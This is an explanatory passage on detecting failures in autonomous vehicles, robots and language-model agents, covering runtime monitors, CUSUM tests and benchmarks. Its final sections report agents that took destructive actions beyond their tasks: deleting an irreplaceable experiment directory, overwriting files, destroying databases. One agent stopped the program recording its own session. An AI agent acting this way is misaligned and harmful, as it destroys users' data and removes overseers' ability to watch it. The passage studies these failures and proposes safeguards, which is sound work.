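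Later simulations confirm that the harm from a gap in detection can outlast the gap. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) hid the vehicle ahead from a car's perception on a highway for more than 0.4 seconds. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs, after the other vehicle had reappeared. The braking system treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object, reassessed the danger from scratch and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A rule that made the car slow down when its perception became unstable cut the collision rate to 9.4%. The tracker in the study by Salay and colleagues would have bridged a gap of 0.4 seconds, so how long a gap must be to become dangerous depends on the system.

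Short gaps aren't always harmless either. When detections switched on and off from frame to frame, Ganiuly and colleagues found that the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. The 2020 study also had an exception, a scenario in which a pedestrian crossed the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognize that it was the same person. Without a continuous track, it couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that their paths would cross. The car became less safe the more often it lost the track, and when it lost the track in about half of all frames, it didn't brake. It needed the speed estimate because a pedestrian at the roadside becomes an obstacle only by moving, whereas a vehicle straight ahead is already in the way.

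Gap length and detection rate can both fail to show that a perception error is dangerous. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) compared cameras with laser sensors in *PEM*, a follow-up that modeled perception errors on real recordings. With only a camera, the car came within a meter of a crossing pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, whereas with a laser sensor it never did. The two systems detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera system's estimates of the pedestrian's position were too inaccurate to predict the collision.

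### Recording cause, effect and reversibility

A temporary cause therefore justifies the label "one-off fault" but says little about how long the failure will last. A useful record of a failure has three separate entries: how long the cause lasted, how long its effect lasted, and whether anything could reverse the effect. These cases show how far the entries can differ:

| Case | Duration of the cause | Duration of the effect | Reversible? |
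|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted throttle in a safe scene | 30 frames | Until the car had braked | Yes, by the normal control loop |
| Renamed chat account | One decision | The remaining 81 turns | Yes, but the agent didn't try |
| Misleading image on the long robot tasks | Two seconds | To the end of the run in 64% of cases | Not by the same policy in the steps left |
| Vehicle ahead lost on a highway | Just over 0.4 seconds | Braking 0.6 seconds late on average | Not after a collision |
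| Sensor causing drag on the underwater vehicle Sentry | The entire dive | Only above 0.6 meters per second | Yes, by slowing down |

The third entry should state who or what could reverse the effect and in how many steps, since another policy or a longer time limit might change the answer. It also has to cover more than the assigned task. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a folder as instructed but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. A record of task success would show no failure, although the files may be permanently lost.

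## Measures and monitors for each pattern

A record of one failure helps engineers understand it, but they need measurements over many steps and runs to see which pattern a system tends to follow. They also need monitors that raise an alarm while the system is running, to limit the damage. Most measurements are averages. An average over a run hides a brief fault, an average of error sizes hides whether the errors share a direction, and an overall error rate hides the few states in which a system keeps failing.

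| Pattern | Measure that reveals it | Measure that hides it | Suitable monitor | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fault | Largest deviation at any step; repeated attempts from the same saved state | Average over a whole run | Alarm on single steps | Retry or vote before acting; undo afterwards |
| Persistent bias | Signed average of deviations from an outside reference | Average size of errors; agreement between repeated attempts | Cumulative test | Recalibrate, or add integral action |
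| State-dependent failure | Error rate in each kind of state; burst lengths; closed-loop trials | Overall error rate; score on recorded data | Check for unfamiliar states or stalled progress | Avoid or leave the state; hand over to a person; collect training data there |

### Single-step alarms and retries

Suppose each movement of a robot differs from its commanded length by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm. An alarm for movements more than 4 mm too long goes off by chance about once in 32,000 movements. A fault that adds 6 mm to one movement triggers the alarm 98% of the time. The same fault changes the average error over 1,000 movements by only 0.006 mm.

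A single-step alarm is of little use against a constant bias. If every movement is 0.1 mm too long, the alarm goes off about once in 21,000 steps, compared with once in 32,000 without the bias. After 21,000 steps, the extra length has added up to about two meters.

Engineers can retry both to respond to a one-off fault and to test for one. If the failure returns after they restore the state from just before it, it was probably not a one-off fault. The pass^k metric makes a similar comparison for whole tasks. A retry can reveal a chance fault in a tool or network connection even if the language model always chooses its most likely output, but it can reveal an unlucky choice of words only if the model chooses partly at random.

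### Signed averages

Suppose one sensor alternates between reading 1 mm too high and 1 mm too low, while another always reads 1 mm too high. The average size of the error is 1 mm for both, but the signed average is zero for the first and 1 mm for the second. Only the signed average shows that a fixed correction would help the second sensor and not the first.

Like any search for a constant offset, a signed average needs a reference outside the loop. It can also miss errors that depend on the state. If a vehicle drifts outward by 10 cm in every turn, it is right of the lane's center in left turns and left of it in right turns, so the average error over equal numbers of each is zero. Engineers therefore have to compute the signed average separately for each kind of state and check that it is the same across them before treating the error as a constant offset.

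Averages are also slow to show a bias that begins partway through operation. If a bias starts after 10,000 good steps, those steps dilute its effect on the average for a long time.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this dilution by discarding old evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent normally gets 3% of its steps wrong, and its operators want to know whether the rate has doubled to 6%. The test has three parts.

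1. Score each step by how much more likely its outcome would be at the higher error rate. An error scores ln(0.06/0.03) = 0.693, and a correct step scores ln(0.94/0.97) = −0.031.
2. Add each score to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero whenever it would become negative: S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + score).
3. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 4.

It takes about 22 correct steps to cancel one error. If errors come at every tenth step, each group of ten steps adds 0.41 to the sum, and the alarm goes off at the tenth error. A one-off error adds far too little to trigger it.

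At the normal rate of 3%, the sum tends to fall by about 0.010 per step and keeps returning to zero. At 6%, it tends to rise:

0.06 × 0.693 − 0.94 × 0.031 ≈ 0.012 per step

Dividing the threshold by this rate gives 4/0.01206, or about 330 steps until the alarm. The true average is shorter, about 270 steps, because the sum can't fall below zero. If errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 7,000 steps. Raising the threshold to 5 would make the average time between false alarms almost three times as long but would add about 80 steps to the delay.

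Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 3% to 4% would take about 2,600 steps by the same division, with scores recalculated for the new rates. The agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* averaged 28 steps in software engineering and 33 in computer use. Even a doubled error rate would take eight to ten such runs to detect, and a rise from 3% to 4% would take 80 or more. Operators can pool runs by carrying the sum over from one to the next. This works for error rates but can fail for signed deviations, because upward drift in some runs cancels downward drift in others.

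Clustered errors cause many more false alarms. Six errors in a row add 4.16, which is enough to trigger an alarm. With independent errors at a rate of 3%, a burst of six or more begins about once in 1.4 billion steps. If the overall rate is still 3% but 40.4% of the steps after an error are also wrong, as Rahman and colleagues found in software engineering, such a burst begins about once in 5,200 steps. Shorter bursts close together cause further false alarms.

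One remedy is to set the threshold from real runs instead of the formula. Another is to count each burst as one event, but the test then can't detect bursts getting longer, so operators would have to track burst length separately.

A CUSUM alarm also doesn't show which pattern is present. The error rate may have risen in every state, or the agent may be spending more time in a state where its error rate was always high.

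### Error rates by state

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in ordinary states and 50% wrong in one rare state, which accounts for 1% of its steps. Its overall error rate is 1.5%. If a new kind of task puts it in the rare state for 10% of its steps, the overall rate rises to 5.9%, although the agent hasn't changed. Separate error rates for the two kinds of state would stay the same and would have shown the danger in advance.

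The difficulty is deciding which states to separate. Engineers can sort steps by speed, lighting, context length or the tool in use, but if they try many divisions, some will show a difference by chance. With 20 irrelevant divisions, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Engineers therefore need to test a suspected trigger on new runs, preferably by adding or removing it on purpose.

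Burst lengths help when nobody knows the relevant division. Long bursts, like those in labeled agent runs, suggest that the errors depend on something that carries over from step to step.

Measuring the error rate in a rare state also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, engineers need about 300 visits to the state without an error. If the state accounts for 1% of steps, that means about 30,000 steps of normal operation. If engineers already know about the state, they can avoid most of these steps by starting trials in it.

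Closed-loop trials are the main way to find states that nobody has thought of, such as the resting position that one robot arm never left.

### How runtime monitors for robots work

While a robot is working, usually nobody knows whether its latest action was an error, so operators can't feed errors directly into a CUSUM. A runtime monitor uses a substitute signal, such as how often the robot revises its plan or how unusual its camera images are. The monitor converts the signal into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

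Researchers usually set the threshold using successful runs, for instance so that at most 5% of them would trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms if new runs resemble the calibration runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC are common measures in this field. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

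A monitor can do well on both measures and still raise mostly false alarms, because neither measure depends on how common failures are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs fail, but only about 15% are correct if one run in 100 fails.

### Consistency between plans

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this overlap to detect failures. At each planning step, their test samples a batch of plans and measures how much they differ from the previous batch over the period both cover. A policy that switches between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right will produce large differences.

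The test adds up these differences over the whole run and compares the total with the totals of successful runs. Agia and colleagues sum the differences because the total can reveal a policy that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout a run, or one that is erratic more often than usual. An alarm on single steps could miss both. The sum resembles a CUSUM without the reset, so it rises in successful runs too.

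In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the consistency test caught 99% of failures, which were mostly erratic, and gave a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. In other experiments, the robots mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong location, and the test caught only 44% of failures.

This blind spot is expected. A policy with a constant bias makes the same mistake in every plan, so its plans agree with one another. A robot that is stuck in one state and plans to stay there also produces plans that agree.

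Agia and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, a general model that watches video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of the steady failures but raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. In 20 trials with a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and gave one false alarm. The video model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable for failures that develop slowly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps the two monitors in these separate roles.

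The consistency test works better with some policies than others. *SAFE* (2025) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.85 for it with the robot model π0-FAST, but only 0.48 with the related π0. These tests sampled ten plans per step to save time, compared with 256 in one of the original experiments.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors a policy without repeated sampling. It compares each plan the policy produces with the one before it and measures the size of the commanded movements. Unusually large movements often come shortly before a failure, when the robot tries to correct its course.

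ActProbe's small neural network has two routes from these signals to its score. One keeps a memory of the run, so it can respond to gradual drift, like a cumulative test. The other passes on the current values directly, so a single abrupt step can raise the score, like a single-step alarm.

On tasks absent from its training data, ActProbe had an average ROC-AUC of 0.74 using only the first quarter of each run, compared with 0.65 for the best version of SAFE. It did not always score higher on tasks that were in its training data. Because its only inputs are the robot's planned movements and a description of the task, it may still miss a policy that makes smooth, normal-sized movements toward the wrong object.

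### Unfamiliar states and learned failure signs

State-dependent failures often occur in states that the training data did not cover. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests monitors that learn what successful runs look like and give high scores to anything unusual. The paper's system, FAIL-Detect, needs no examples of failure. Its threshold changes during a run because some phases of a task produce higher scores than others, even in successful runs.

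Xu and colleagues compared several scores, most of them computed from the robot's recent camera images and joint positions. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since an operator would have to choose one score in advance. The most consistent score took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Agia and colleagues' consistency test.

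This signal can cause false alarms because an unfamiliar state isn't always dangerous. When Xu and colleagues gave a real robot a crumpled towel or one of a new color, most of the monitors calibrated on familiar conditions became much less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run. Successful runs in these conditions were often slow and jerky, so some false alarms may have reflected a real decline in performance. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a robot has no such runs when it first enters a new setting.

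FAIL-Detect may also miss a slow drift, because its scores use only the last couple of observations and a small bias can leave each observation looking normal. Xu and colleagues suggest that scores based on longer histories might do better.

*SAFE* trains a monitor on the robot model's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an action. The training data include both successful and failed runs, each labeled only by its outcome. In plots of these activations for one robot model, failing runs from different tasks fell in the same region. When a robot dropped a pot, for example, its activations moved into that region. The monitor may therefore recognize failure in tasks it was not trained on.

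In simulation, the better of the monitor's two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The monitor is likely to miss failures that look different from those in its training data. Huang and colleagues argue that activations mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behavior, so a monitor may partly learn what its training tasks looked like.

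*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on the same 600 simulated runs of one robot model, half of them failures. The results support both concerns about new settings, though more strongly for novelty scores. When the monitors had trained on all six tasks, the ROC-AUC was 0.93 for SAFE and 0.90 for a version of FAIL-Detect. On tasks left out of training, SAFE fell to 0.90 and FAIL-Detect to 0.63.

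### Lost progress and predicted failure

The monitor that Bhardwaj and colleagues propose estimates from the model's activations how much of the task remains. It compares this with the amount that should remain if the run were proceeding at the average pace:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the monitor estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35. Training the monitor requires only successful runs, because the share of the task remaining is known at each step of those runs.

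A stuck robot eventually triggers this alarm because the expected share keeps falling while the estimate stays the same. The signal therefore suits the steady failures that a consistency test misses. In the simulated runs, its ROC-AUC was 0.91, close to SAFE's, although its training data contained no failures.

A lag takes time to build up, so the alarm often comes late. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run, 54% after three quarters and 64% by the end.

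Measuring progress can also miss one-off accidents. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot that had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. The monitor's ROC-AUC for single moments was 0.26, worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that beans can spill by chance during a normal pour, and the spill covers only a small part of the camera image. But these data don't establish that explanation, because there were only 20 runs per task, and the monitor's result on the same pouring task was 0.84 when it had trained on other tasks instead.

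All the monitors so far judge past events or the policy's current plan, without predicting the plan's outcome. But a robot's surroundings can look normal right up to the action that ruins the task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two scores. One rates the current camera image for signs of failure, and the other does the same for a prediction of how the situation would look after the next few planned actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

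With the robot model OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks, ReAP raised its first alarm in a failed run a third of the way through on average, compared with 64% of the way through for SAFE. These averages count missed failures as alarms at the very end. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 81% for a competitor whose alarms came on average 81% of the way through. ReAP's advantage on these tasks was therefore earlier warning, not better separation of failures from successes. Earlier warnings matter because a delay of 1.6 seconds more than halved the success rate of corrections in one of the experiments with misleading images.

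ReAP looks only a few actions ahead. A constant bias may do almost no visible harm over such a short period, so this monitor could also miss it until the deviation is large.

Running several monitors at once makes sense because these signals miss different failures, but it can also produce more false alarms. If two monitors each give a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, up to 10% of successful runs will have at least one.

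### Locating mistakes in agent runs

Operators of language-model agents can monitor them by reading what they wrote and did. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues labeled ended on a step that looked correct, so a monitor that checks only the final step would miss most failures. The agents were also poor at catching their own mistakes. In 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it, and without an error message to prompt it, an agent noticed its mistake in only about one run in seven.

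Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse to test whether other models can do better. It contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps, each labeled correct or incorrect. A model reads a complete run and must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. Of the six general-purpose models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on flawed software-engineering runs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on flawed computer-use runs, at 32.3%.

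GPT-5.5 identified the exact step of the first mistake in 22% of the flawed software runs and came within three steps in 49%. Human annotators did not always agree on the exact step either. An answer a step or two early may be good enough for an operator who wants to restore a saved state, but a late one could leave the mistake in place.

The models seemed much better at telling whether a run contained any mistake at all, but in computer use and software engineering the best ones barely beat a program that flags every run. The usual measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged runs that are flawed with the share of flawed runs that are flagged. The best scores were 88% in computer use and 70% in software engineering. Flagging every run would score 86% and 68%, because 541 of the 721 computer-use runs and 306 of the 600 software runs contained a mistake. The margin was wider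 on the shorter science runs, where the top score was 80% and flagging every run would score 54%.

GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed software runs, but 39% of the software runs it flagged were correct, so as a monitor it would interrupt a lot of sound work. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the flawed runs and would miss most failures.

### Choosing among runs with Scout

Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run. Scout has four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general-purpose models. They first trained it to imitate written analyses that led to the correct labels, then trained it further on the same runs by rewarding accurate labels.

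Any monitor for rare errors could be rewarded for labeling everything as correct, and Scout's reward was designed to prevent this. About 91% of the steps in the training data were correct. If the reward were the average of the share of correct steps that Scout recognizes and the share of wrong steps that it recognizes, Scout could label every step as correct and get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a reward of 0.5. The researchers therefore multiplied the two shares for runs that contained a mistake, so the same strategy earns zero on this part of the reward. A smaller part rewards the right verdict on the whole run, which Scout can learn from before it can find individual mistakes.

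On runs it was not trained on, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the general-purpose models did. Rahman and colleagues also used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-use tasks with five attempts each, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time. This compares with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, and 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6.

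The gain from 81.8% to 90.2% is seven or eight tasks. The gains were smaller on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and on the science tasks (50.1% to 53.2%). Scout may have helped most with computer use because most of its training runs came from there.

Choosing among runs has the same limits as retrying. It doesn't help when a bias or a hard state makes every attempt fail, and the rejected attempts must do no harm.

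Scout read each run after the run had ended, so the experiment didn't test it as a live alarm. A live monitor would have to recognize a mistake before its consequences appeared. Rahman and colleagues hope a model like Scout could eventually stop an agent in time to reverse its first mistake.

### Unsafe actions in runs that passed

A monitor that checks only for task success can miss the most serious errors. Rahman and colleagues searched all 2,518 runs for unsafe actions, including successful ones. A language model judged whether each suspicious action was necessary, whether it was reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. It flagged 65 actions as unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged the risk. The most common types were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13).

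In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The agent then finished the project, and the automatic check counted the task as solved. Another agent stopped the program that was recording the agent's session and was also credited with solving its task.

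Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. This is a small share of the runs, but a success rate would count each of these as a success.

The timing of these actions suggests that they depend on the system's state, even though each looks like a one-off fault because a single command does the damage. Many came late in long runs, when the agent's context was filling up or it was trying to free resources. Operators could therefore watch more closely when disk space or context runs low.

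Unsafe actions are hard to detect from the command text alone. A search for suspicious character patterns would have missed 77% of them, because the same command can be harmless in one directory and disastrous in another. Step labels were not enough either, since 54% of the unsafe actions were on steps labeled "correct".

Neither a retry nor a later alarm can undo an irreversible action. The surrounding program can instead hold any command that deletes or overwrites data until a person or a separate check approves it. It can also keep backups that the agent has no permission to change. Backups protect data even when the dangerous command isn't recognized, and one would have saved the deleted experiment.
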